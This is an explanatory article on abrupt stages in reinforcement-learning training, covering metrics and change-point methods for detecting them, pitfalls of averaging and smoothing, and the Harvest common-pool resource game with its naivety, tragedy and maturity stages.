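# Stages of learning in reinforcement-learning agents: abrupt changes in behaviour and reward over long training runs

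## Reinforcement learning, social dilemmas and what counts as a stage

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Agents train over hundreds or thousands of plays of a task, and their results do not always improve steadily. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained a group of agents to pick apples in a shared orchard where apples regrow only near other apples. The agents kept getting better at finding and picking apples, and after about 900 plays the harvest collapsed. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per play as at the start, when they moved at random.

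An agent alone on a small map of the same game improved steadily, so the collapse has something to do with several agents learning together. Explaining it requires terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### Episodes, returns and policies

The following definitions are standard, and the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives them in full. A task runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which may be negative, and the environment moves to a new state. An *episode* is one complete play, from reset to a final state or a step limit. Training is usually measured in episodes, but this measure is imperfect because an agent gathers more experience in a long episode than in a short one. Albrecht and colleagues therefore plot progress against total steps.

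The *return* is the total reward that an agent collects in one episode. Many algorithms discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives after twenty steps adds about 3.6 to the return. 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that play ends after any given step, an interpretation that matters for repeated games.

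A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. It assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s, and in current work it is usually a neural network. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices.

An agent that only repeats what has worked so far may miss something better. To avoid this, agents commonly use an *exploration rate*, ε. With probability ε the agent picks a random action, and otherwise it takes the one it currently rates best. Training often starts with ε at 1 and lowers it towards zero. Because chance strongly affects the results, researchers repeat a run many times, changing only the *seed* (the starting point of the random number generator), to see how much of a result is due to luck.

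### Two ways to learn

Q-learning builds a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) stands for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The reward just received is r, the new state is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the new state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the error is 3.5, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 2.35. In a fixed environment, this procedure provably converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks so that its values sum to infinity while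 their squares have a finite sum. Setting α to 1/k at the k-th visit meets the second condition. Practitioners commonly use a constant α, which doesn't meet it, because it learns faster. In large tasks a neural network replaces the table, and the method becomes a deep Q-network, the kind of learner that Perolat and colleagues used for the apple pickers.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, plays a batch of episodes with the current policy, and for every action taken it adds up the reward that followed. It then changes the network's parameters w along an estimate of the slope of the expected return R:

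∇R(w) = E( Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) )

Gₜ is the reward collected from step t onward, so actions that preceded a lot of reward become more probable. A policy trained this way can usefully settle on any mixture of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, and an agent that mostly takes its top-rated action cannot represent that mixture. The policy also determines which states the agent visits, which complicates learning because each update changes the data for the next one, even when the agent is alone.

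### When everyone is learning

With several agents in one environment, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. The most direct approach is to let every agent run its own copy of a single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of the scenery. Agents of this kind are *independent learners*. From the side of agent i, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after its own action aᵢ is

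Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the others, π₋ᵢ for the probability that their policies produce those actions, and the sum runs over everything they might do. The rules of the game, P, stay fixed. The policies π₋ᵢ change every time another agent updates, so agent i is learning about an environment that alters as it learns.

This is the *moving-target problem*, or non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) treats it as what distinguishes multi-agent from single-agent learning. A lone Q-learner has a mild version of the problem, since its update target contains its own changing estimates, but its environment stays fixed.

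The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment's dynamics stay fixed, so it does not apply when several agents are learning at once. Albrecht and colleagues note that the known proofs for multi-agent learning cover restricted cases and mostly single algorithms, and that some cover only games with two agents and two actions. The return also becomes harder to interpret. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, because another agent has updated its policy. The return is therefore no longer guaranteed to rise, and a fall does not show that the agent has got worse.

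Independent learning still often works. Albrecht and colleagues trained two independent Q-learners on a grid with two items, one of which both agents had to collect together. Over 50 runs, the pair converged to the best joint policy. They learned faster than a central learner that chose actions for both agents, because each agent had only 6 actions to explore in each state, while the central learner had 36 joint actions. However, the agents in this task have largely the same interests.

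### Social dilemmas

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025). The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff.

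| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Yet both agents would do better if they both cooperated, since each would get 3 instead of 1.

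The payoffs in this table reproduce the puzzle of the apple pickers. If both agents start by choosing at random, each earns 2.25 per round on average. Against a random partner, defecting earns an average of 3 and cooperating 1.5, so a learner that compares the two will drift towards defection. If only one agent did this, its return would rise to 3. When both do, each ends up with 1, less than half of what it earned from random play, even though each agent always moved towards the better reply to its partner.

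Real Q-learners do not have to follow that path. Albrecht and colleagues describe an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) of an idealised Q-learner with infinitely small learning steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, this learner's play can stay chaotic and earn a higher average reward than mutual defection.

When the game is repeated, a policy can respond to what happened earlier. A famous example is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability γ. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation scores 3 every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − γ). Constant defection scores 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worse than constant cooperation if γ exceeds 1/2. A policy that alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worse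 than constant cooperation if γ exceeds 2/3. Above that threshold, constant cooperation is a best reply to tit-for-tat.

Even so, learners will not necessarily end up cooperating. Defection is the best reply to a partner that always defects, whatever the value of γ, so once two agents both always defect, neither gains by changing its policy alone. If both agents know which round is the last, they also have no incentive to cooperate in that round. Finally, an agent needs some memory to play tit-for-tat. The learners that Goll and colleagues study play the same game repeatedly but do not condition their choices on past rounds, so they cannot reciprocate.

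The orchard is a different kind of dilemma, a *shared-resource dilemma*, which economists discuss as the tragedy of the commons. Fisheries and groundwater are the usual examples. It is hard to keep anyone out, and every unit one user takes leaves less for the rest. A renewable resource has a stock, such as the fish in the sea, and a flow, the new fish that the stock produces each year. Taking too much now shrinks the stock and reduces all later flow. A user who takes one more unit keeps the whole gain but bears only a share of the damage, so each user still has reason to take more well after it starts to hurt the group. A sole owner bears all of the damage, which is consistent with the steady improvement of the agent that had its map to itself.

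Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a learning agent here has no single "cooperate" action. Restraint is a pattern of behaviour over hundreds of steps, and the dilemma arises only once the agent is skilled enough to over-harvest. Random agents leave the stock healthy because they pick apples too inefficiently to deplete it.

A poor outcome of this kind can last for the whole of a training run. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) studies a related problem, in which individuals give up reward to provide a benefit that others share. In runs of up to 1,600 episodes, the learners' welfare was below that of randomly moving agents at every checkpoint from episode 20 onward. Their movement still changed during training. In some conditions groups of agents began to travel across the space together, and in some the travelling disappeared with further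 training.

### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Researchers who study such changes often borrow the words "phase" and "phase transition" from physics, and they use them for different things.

One meaning is a quick change during a single training run. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to steer a mouse through a grid to a piece of cheese. They tracked its *regret*, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the current policy's. Regret stayed roughly constant during long *plateaus*, which they call phases, and dropped quickly between them. Early on, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. By the final phase, it went straight to the cheese.

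Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this kind of change a dynamical transition, to distinguish it from a Bayesian one. In a Bayesian transition, most of the probability in a distribution over all the solutions a network could represent jumps from one group of solutions to another. This can happen at a critical sample size as the amount of data grows, and the definition does not involve a training run. Chen and colleagues conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one, but Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the exact link between the distribution and the path of an actual training run is still an open problem.

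The third usage describes how behaviour changes with a setting of the experiment. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a common goal under 19 combinations of grid size and crowding, and drew a phase map showing which combinations left them coordinated, fragile or jammed. Crossing a boundary on this map means changing the grid or the number of agents and training again from scratch. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the payoff setting at which cooperation collapses, and finds that this threshold shifts as exploration increases. The threshold depends partly on the cut-off chosen for collapse, which the study sets at cooperation below 0.55 for one network design and below 0.15 for another, whose cooperation was much lower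 to begin with.

A stage in the third sense does not imply a stage in the first, or vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse. A map can have a sharp boundary even when learning is gradual in every run on either side of it. Runs at a single point on the map can also change many times. In Yamaguchi's runs on a sparsely populated 24-by-24 grid, close to a boundary, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered.

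"Phase" can also mean a period of behaviour within one episode. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) found that trained agents foraging in unfamiliar arenas switched from broad exploration to revisiting known food patches. The networks' weights were fixed during these tests, so the switch came from the finished policy rather than from further training.

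From here on, "stage" and "transition" have the first meaning unless stated otherwise. A *stage* is a stretch of training in which behaviour stays of one kind, and a *transition* is a change from one stage to the next that is short compared with the stages on either side. Behaviour is the criterion because reward can be a poor guide to it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that agents with a restricted field of view behaved very differently from those with a full one, in ways that the final performance figures did not show. When several agents learn together, one agent's return may also drop because of what another has learned, so the criterion is the behaviour of the whole group.

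The definition sets no upper limit on how long a stage can last, and some stages last longer than the experiment. Goll and colleagues identify conditions under which two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma appear to an outside observer to have settled into stable cooperation. They use a model to show that the cooperation is *metastable*, meaning that it lasts long enough to look permanent and then ends without any change from outside.

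## Finding stages in per-episode records

Training logs usually record a few numbers for each episode, almost always including the return. Looking only at the return can miss a change in behaviour, because quite different behaviour can produce the same return. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that choose at random each earn 2.25 per round on average. Two agents that both cooperate in 62.5% of rounds and both defect in the rest earn the same average, since 0.625 × 3 + 0.375 × 1 = 2.25. If a pair switched from random choices to matched ones, its return curve would stay flat.

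Returns are also noisy. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained a speaker that sees which coloured landmark is the goal and a listener that has to go there using the speaker's message. At episode 20,000, halfway through training, they changed the reward so that a different landmark became the target. A standard statistical test for change, run on the raw returns, detected the switch in only one of three runs, about 18,400 episodes late.

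Perolat and colleagues argue that when agents' interests partly conflict, no single number adequately tracks the state of the group. They therefore followed four.

### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Take an episode of T steps with N agents, and let Rᵢ be the return of agent i. The four social outcome metrics are then:

efficiency = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T

equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

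sustainability = (1/N) · Σᵢ tᵢ

peace = (N·T − agent-steps in time-out) / T

Here tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects a reward. Peace is the average number of agents in play. An agent in the apple orchard can hit another with a beam that removes it from play for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency in words as an average over players, but their formula adds up the players' returns and divides by the episode length. The figures below use the formula.

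Suppose four agents play two episodes of 1,000 steps each. In episode A, they pick apples at an even rate throughout. In episode B, they pick at an even rate until the last apple is gone at step 400, and by then they have hit one another ten times.

| | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 40, 30, 30 |
| Time-outs | none | ten, of 25 steps each |
| Efficiency | 0.4 | 0.16 |
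| Equality | 1 | 0.84 |
| Sustainability | about 500 | about 200 |
| Peace | 4 | 3.75 |

For equality in episode B, the differences within the six pairs of agents are 20, 30, 30, 10, 10 and 0, which add up to 100. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it comes to 200. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 160 = 1,280, so equality is 1 − 200/1,280, or about 0.84. Ten time-outs of 25 steps take up 250 of the 4,000 agent-steps, so peace is 3,750/1,000 = 3.75.

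Each of the four metrics means little alone. Equality is 1 even if four agents pick only one apple each. If one agent takes everything, equality falls only to 1/N, here 0.25, so a value of 0.84 is less equal than it may look. The metrics are more useful when they move in different directions. Late in the orchard agents' training, efficiency rose while peace fell, and a log of returns alone would have shown only the recovery in efficiency.

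### Other instruments

These formulas suit harvesting games. Sustainability, for instance, is of little use in a game that gives reward only at the end. A more general method is to count particular acts per episode, as researchers did with the movement of boxes and ramps in a game of hide-and-seek. But researchers must know in advance which acts matter, because a new strategy that uses none of the counted acts will not show up in the counts.

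In games with only a few possible outcomes, a log can record how often each one occurs. In the prisoner's dilemma, random play produces each of the four outcomes 25% of the time, while the matched play described earlier produces mutual cooperation 62.5% of the time and mutual defection 37.5% of the time. Both patterns have the same return, but their outcome shares differ. Outcome shares can't distinguish two agents that always cooperate from two that play tit-for-tat, because both pairs cooperate in every round. To tell these pairs apart, a researcher has to force one agent to defect once and watch how the other responds.

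Some changes inside the network affect behaviour only later, or not at all. To find them, researchers record the network's internal activity and train a small classifier to predict a fact about the game from it, such as who holds the flag in Capture the Flag. If the classifier does no better than chance at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) and is nearly always right at a later one, the network has learned to represent that fact between the two checkpoints, though the agent may not use it.

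A researcher who does not know what to look for can let an algorithm group the measurements. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) does this with hidden Markov models. In such a model, a run is always in one of a small number of unobserved states, and it moves between them with fixed probabilities. Each state tends to produce measurements of a certain kind. Fitting the model to many runs produces a diagram of the states and the routes between them, which makes it easier to spot a run that took an unusual route. The researcher still has to choose what to measure.

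In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) use a *recurrence plot*, which needs no list of states. They compare the agents' parameters at every pair of times i and j during training and mark the point (i, j) if the distance between them is below a tolerance. They set the tolerance so that a fixed share of points, for example 8%, is marked. A stage would appear as a filled square on the diagonal, because all the moments within it resemble one another, and a return to an earlier stage would appear as a filled block away from the diagonal. Regularly spaced diagonal lines indicate a cycle. Rudd-Jones and colleagues found such lines in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Networks with different parameters can behave alike, so a recurrence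 plot of action probabilities is more suitable when stages are defined by behaviour.

When the likely policies are known beforehand, it is simpler to measure how far the current policy is from each of them. Elliott and colleagues did this for the mouse in the grid, with a cutoff at 15% of the greatest possible distance. With a cutoff above 16%, their procedure detects a middle stage too early, and with a cutoff below 5% it detects no stages.

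### A case where the score hid the stages

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent that moves through a simulated landscape containing several coloured spheres. It gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right cyclic order and loses a point for each wrong one. The order varies from task to task, and the agent has to work it out. Following the cycle in either direction earns points, so a random guess at the order of n spheres is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. An expert bot that knows the order moves through the same landscape, and the researchers can hide the bot partway through an episode.

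They wanted to know how much the agent learns from the expert within an episode, and they built a metric for it:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode (A_full), leaves halfway (A_half) or never appears (A_solo). Here are the results for three kinds of agent, using invented scores and E = 20.

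| | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the expert but forgets | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order by itself | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

In the simplest experiment, on flat ground with four spheres, the agent explored at first, and neither its score nor the CT metric improved much. CT then climbed to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the bot, and approached 1 as the agent began to remember the route after the bot had gone. Finally, CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising. By then the agent was trying different orders of the spheres for itself and, once it had found the right one, running the cycle more efficiently than the bot.

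Distinguishing the four stages requires both the score and the metric. After the initial exploration, the score alone looks like one long improvement. The metric alone is close to 0 both for an agent that can do nothing and for one that needs no help.

The evidence for what the agent was doing at each point is good but incomplete. A CT of 0.75 suggests pure following, but an agent that remembers part of the route could get the same value, for example with A_full at 80% of the expert's score, A_half at 70% and A_solo at 0. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity and checked their interpretation against videos. They describe the four stages from a single representative seed. In a second experiment that started from the same task, the agent went through the first three stages in the same order.

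That second experiment also had a curriculum. Whenever CT on the training tasks exceeded 0.8, the program raised the maximum world size, up to a limit of 37 metres across. CT stayed above 0.7, and the agent never became independent of the expert. Its score fell because a larger world lowers the highest score anyone can reach, not because it played worse. In a third experiment, the curriculum varied many features of the task at once. CT on a fixed set of test tasks dipped after about 100 hours of training, when the training tasks began to get harder, and recovered by about 150 hours. The agent's ability did drop temporarily, but the schedule of tasks triggered the drop. Researchers therefore have to plot the curriculum next to the metrics if they want to attribute a change to learning.

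### Placing a boundary

Researchers set most published stage boundaries by looking at a curve. Perolat and colleagues placed theirs at about episodes 900 and 1,500 this way, and the four stages of the cultural-transmission agent are shown as coloured bands on a plot. This works well enough for large changes, but two readers may disagree by hundreds of episodes, and the method is tedious for 500 runs.

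A threshold is easier to repeat. *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes*, a study of rats, defines the moment of learning as the first of three correct trials after which the animal is correct on at least 80% of the remaining trials in the session. Only ten sessions met this rule. As a check, the researchers plotted cumulative reward, where a sudden improvement appears as a kink. For each possible trial, they fitted one straight line to the data before it and another to the data after it, with at least five trials on either side, and picked the trial with the largest increase in slope. The two methods largely agreed.

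*Change-point detection* does without a preset level. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, describe its common form. The method divides a record into segments, measures how badly each segment fits a simple model, and adds a penalty for complexity. With a constant penalty β per change, it looks for the division that minimises

total = Σ misfit of each segment + β · number of changes

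A common measure of misfit is the squared distance of each value from the mean of its segment. Suppose agents hit one another 2, 3, 2, 3, 8, 7, 8 and 7 times in eight successive episodes. The procedure finds the division with the least misfit for each number of changes, adds the penalty, and takes the lowest total.

| Changes | Best division | Misfit | Total, β = 5 | Total, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
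| 0 | all eight together | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 2 3 2 3 / 8 7 8 7 | 2 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | as above, with one value split off | 1.67 | 11.67 | 2.07 |
| 7 | every episode separate | 0 | 35 | 1.4 |

With β = 5 the method finds one boundary, between the fourth and fifth episodes. With β = 0.2 it puts a boundary between every pair of episodes, because the penalty for extra boundaries is smaller than the noise they remove. With β above 50 it finds none. Any penalty between 1/3 and 50 gives the same single boundary here, which is a good sign that the boundary is real.

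A record of eight episodes can be divided into stages in 128 ways, and a record of a thousand in 2⁹⁹⁹, which is too many for any program to try. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) presents PELT, an algorithm that finds the exact optimum by discarding candidates that cannot be optimal. Its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the record if the number of changes does too and certain other conditions hold.

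Real records are less tidy than the example. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies PELT to a measure of how a population of language models drifts over time. The chosen penalty gave 5 change points. Dividing it by √3 gave 17, and multiplying it by √3 gave 3. The paper treats the boundaries that survive the largest penalty as the strongest candidates. It seems reasonable to report only those, or at least the counts at all three penalties.

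A bigger problem is that the method can find stages where there are none. The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 rises steadily, and a single straight line fits it exactly. With β = 5, however, the total is 42 with no change, 15 with one, 14.5 with two and 17 with three. The method therefore picks two boundaries and reports three stages, although nothing sudden happened. As Truong and colleagues point out, the choice of cost function determines which types of change a method can detect. A cost based on segment means treats every segment as flat, so before accepting its boundaries one should check whether a sloping line fits the same stretch just as well.

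The squared-distance cost also corresponds to normally distributed noise of constant size, as *Change Point Detection by Cross-Entropy Maximization* (2020) explains. The noise in training records often changes in size, since returns tend to become steadier as agents explore less.

### How averages and plots create or hide jumps

Papers on reinforcement learning usually plot the mean over several seeds, which can hide abrupt transitions in individual runs. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 1 within a single episode, the first at episode 100, the next at 200 and so on up to 1,000, the mean rises by 0.1 every hundred episodes. After a little smoothing, it becomes a straight ramp 900 episodes long. The mean is 0.5 at episode 550, although each run is only ever at 0 or 1.

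Psychologists have long known that averaging can hide the shape of individual learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that the smooth learning curve of animal psychology is largely a product of averaging, and that most individual animals go from little responding to full responding quite abruptly. Human data suggest something similar. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 individual curves from four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements in each. A model made of several pieces fitted the curves significantly better than one smooth law, even after allowing for its greater complexity. Performance typically dipped briefly where two pieces joined, then surpassed its earlier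 level.

Not every smooth average hides jumps. Harris fitted individual rats' responses with the kind of curve that Gallistel and colleagues had recommended. The rats often began responding late, but their responding then rose relatively gradually. A model in which learning grows smoothly, and the rat responds only once learning passes a threshold, fitted each rat's responses just as well. A late start therefore doesn't prove a sudden change in what the animal has learned. Finding out how a particular set of runs behaved requires looking at the individual curves.

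Averaging over seeds does little to blur an abrupt change when its timing depends on the training settings rather than on chance. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) examines abrupt collapses in reward when language models are trained by reinforcement learning. At each of four learning rates, three seeds collapsed in the same batch of training data, so the mean reward falls as sharply as the reward in each run.

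When transitions happen at different times in different runs, researchers can shift each run so that its transition falls at time zero, then average the runs. This recovers the shape of a real jump, but it can also create a false one. If ten runs of pure noise are aligned at their largest upward steps, their average will also have an upward step at zero. Researchers should therefore align the runs using one metric and test for a jump in a different one.

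Smoothing has similar effects on a single run. A moving average over 100 episodes turns an instant jump into a ramp 100 episodes long. Because neighbouring points share 99 of their 100 episodes, it also turns pure noise into slow waves that can easily be mistaken for stages. Smoothing can also cause false alarms in statistical tests. When Saberi Khomami and Vassileva smoothed their returns over just eight episodes, the same test that had missed the switch of reward detected it after about 104 episodes on average, but it also raised about 298 alarms before the switch and 286 extra ones after it. Some of the early alarms may reflect real learning, but the test assumes that values are independent, and neighbouring averages shared seven of their eight episodes. Their own method, which measures how variable the smoothed return is before testing it, took about 251 episodes to detect the switch,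 with about 11 alarms before and 11 extra ones after.

A logarithmic time axis stretches the beginning of a run and compresses the end. On an axis from 1 to 10,000 episodes, a slow change from episode 8,000 to 10,000 takes up 20% of the width on a linear scale but about 2% on a logarithmic one, where it looks abrupt.

Pass-or-fail scores can also make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a task requires ten correct actions in a row, and the agent's chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 100% over training. Halfway through, that chance is 75%, but the agent completes the task only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Nearly all of the improvement in the completion rate therefore comes in the second half of training. A plot of correct actions per attempt would show a straight line.

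Exploration schedules are a particular hazard in reinforcement learning because they can make the return jump while the agent learns nothing. Suppose an agent with eight actions already rates the right one highest at every step. With an exploration rate of 0.5, it takes that action with probability 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, and gets ten in a row right 0.3% of the time. With a rate of 0.1, it takes the right action about 91% of the time and gets ten in a row right about 40% of the time. If the schedule lowers the rate quickly, the success rate rises abruptly.

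### Checks on a claimed stage

Anyone who claims to have found a stage should first plot each seed separately and report how many runs made the transition and when. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies *grokking*, in which a network abruptly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. It recommends treating a dramatic transition in a single run as a hypothesis to refute. In its experiments, even harmless numerical differences could change the outcome of individual runs, so it also advises fixing and reporting the device and the number of processor threads, and comparing conditions seed by seed.

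Using only a few seeds is risky even when nobody averages them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that runs of the same model can split into a successful group and a failing one. As models get larger, the share of successes changes gradually, but the most common result flips from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher with one seed per size will probably see that flip as a sudden gain. The same sampling problem arises when comparing successive checkpoints of training instead of model sizes. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* adds that a small sample can miss rare runs altogether. In its grokking experiments, the informative runs were the few that converged faster than the rest.

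A boundary should also appear in more than one metric, and the metrics should be reasonably independent. Efficiency is only the sum of the returns divided by a constant, so a jump in both is one piece of evidence. A jump in efficiency together with a change in outcome shares, or in the number of hits per episode, is much stronger evidence. The boundary should stay roughly where it is when the researcher changes the smoothing window, the cutoff or the penalty. The change should also last longer than the ordinary ups and downs of training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's true performance can repeatedly get worse and recover even when a single agent learns a single task. A dip lasting a few checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of a stage.

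Finally, the change in behaviour has to appear even with exploration turned off. Echevarrieta and colleagues note that many learning curves come from training data, to avoid running separate tests, although earlier work found such estimates optimistic. The alternative is to freeze saved checkpoints and test them on a fixed set of tasks never used in training. The cultural-transmission researchers did this with recordings of a human player as the expert. The recordings stayed the same, so any change in the result had to come from the agent. For policies that are meant to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, turning exploration off means removing only the added random moves, because forcing the agent to take its most probable action would test a different policy.

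Exploration during training still affects the agents' behaviour after they are frozen. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues varied the final exploration rate in matching pennies, agents with a final rate of zero settled at a fixed point, while those with a small positive rate cycled. At higher rates, the cycles lost much of their structure. If a claimed transition coincides with a change in the exploration schedule, the most direct test is to train again with the schedule shifted by a few hundred episodes and see whether the transition shifts too.

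## Learning that first ruins and then restores a shared resource

Perolat and colleagues called their apple orchard the commons game, and later researchers mostly use variants of it under the name Harvest. It probably provides the clearest published example of a group whose learning first lowers everyone's return and then raises it again. The rules are simple enough to trace each change to its cause.

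### The rules

Twelve agents share a large open map for episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At each step it can move in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and there are no other rewards or penalties.

Whether a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the empty spot:

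| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

For example, a patch might have five apple sites in the shape of a plus sign, so that every site lies within two squares of every other. With three apples left, each of the two empty sites regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step, so the patch yields 0.1 apples per step, or about 100 over an episode. With two apples left, each of the three empty sites regrows one with probability only 0.01, and the yield drops to 0.03 per step. An agent that strips the patch gets five apples, and then nothing grows there until the next episode.

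The shooter spends time aiming the beam, and a hit removes the target for 25 steps, during which it cannot eat. The beam does not directly change either player's reward. In the laboratory games that inspired this one, human players could instead pay a fee to fine someone. Perolat and colleagues preferred removal because it acts within the game and not just on the scores.

Each agent learns independently, using a small deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a discount factor of 0.99. The agents cannot communicate, and their rewards include no term for the group.

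### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

Perolat and colleagues divide training into three stages. The first, *naivety*, lasts until about episode 900. The agents start by wandering at random and eating any apples they bump into. Apples stay plentiful throughout each episode, and efficiency is already near its peak. The agents gradually learn to head for dense clusters of apples. They find no use for the beam and fire it less and less, so peace rises. Sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their apples, is already falling.

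The *tragedy* stage begins when sustainability suddenly plunges. In a recording made after 1,100 episodes of training, the agents have eaten every apple by about step 500, and none grow back for the rest of the episode. During this stage, the harvest falls to less than half of what random play produced.

From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recover while peace declines. Perolat and colleagues call this stage *maturity*, and it continues to the end of training. Efficiency and sustainability eventually rise slightly above their original levels. In a recording made after 3,900 episodes, the stock of apples lasts the whole episode.

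### Why skill lowers everyone's return

An agent that learns to walk straight to a cluster collects more than neighbours that still wander at random, so its learning algorithm reinforces the habit. The other eleven agents are learning the same thing, and once the combined picking of all twelve agents outpaces regrowth, the clusters thin out. Thinner clusters regrow more slowly, so the same amount of picking does more damage, and some clusters are emptied and never regrow. This feedback probably explains why sustainability falls so abruptly, even if the agents' skill improves gradually.

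The agents could still stop before the last apple, but each usually gains more by continuing to harvest, as the plus-shaped patch illustrates. Reducing the patch from three apples to two gives an agent 1 apple now and lowers the yield by 0.07 apples per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that steady loss is worth 0.07/(1 − 0.99), or 7 apples, so a sole owner should leave the apple alone. An agent that can expect only a twelfth of whatever grows loses about 0.6 apples and gains 1, so it should take the apple. Even this calculation overstates the benefit of leaving the apple, because it assumes that the apple would stay on the tree, when one of the eleven other agents would probably eat it.

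### Why conflict brings the apples back

During the tragedy, apples are scarce, and an agent that removes a rival can eat an apple the rival would have taken. Firing the beam, which was useless when apples were plentiful, now increases an agent's reward. According to Perolat and colleagues, the agents first learn to fire when apples are very scarce, and then learn to fire when apples are more and more abundant.

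Every hit also removes an agent from the map for 25 steps. To keep four of the twelve agents out of play on average, the group would need 160 hits per 1,000-step episode (4 × 1,000/25), or about 13 per agent. The remaining eight could then pick quickly without exhausting the stock. Each agent fires to get more apples for itself, and the reduced harvesting is a side effect that benefits every agent still in play.

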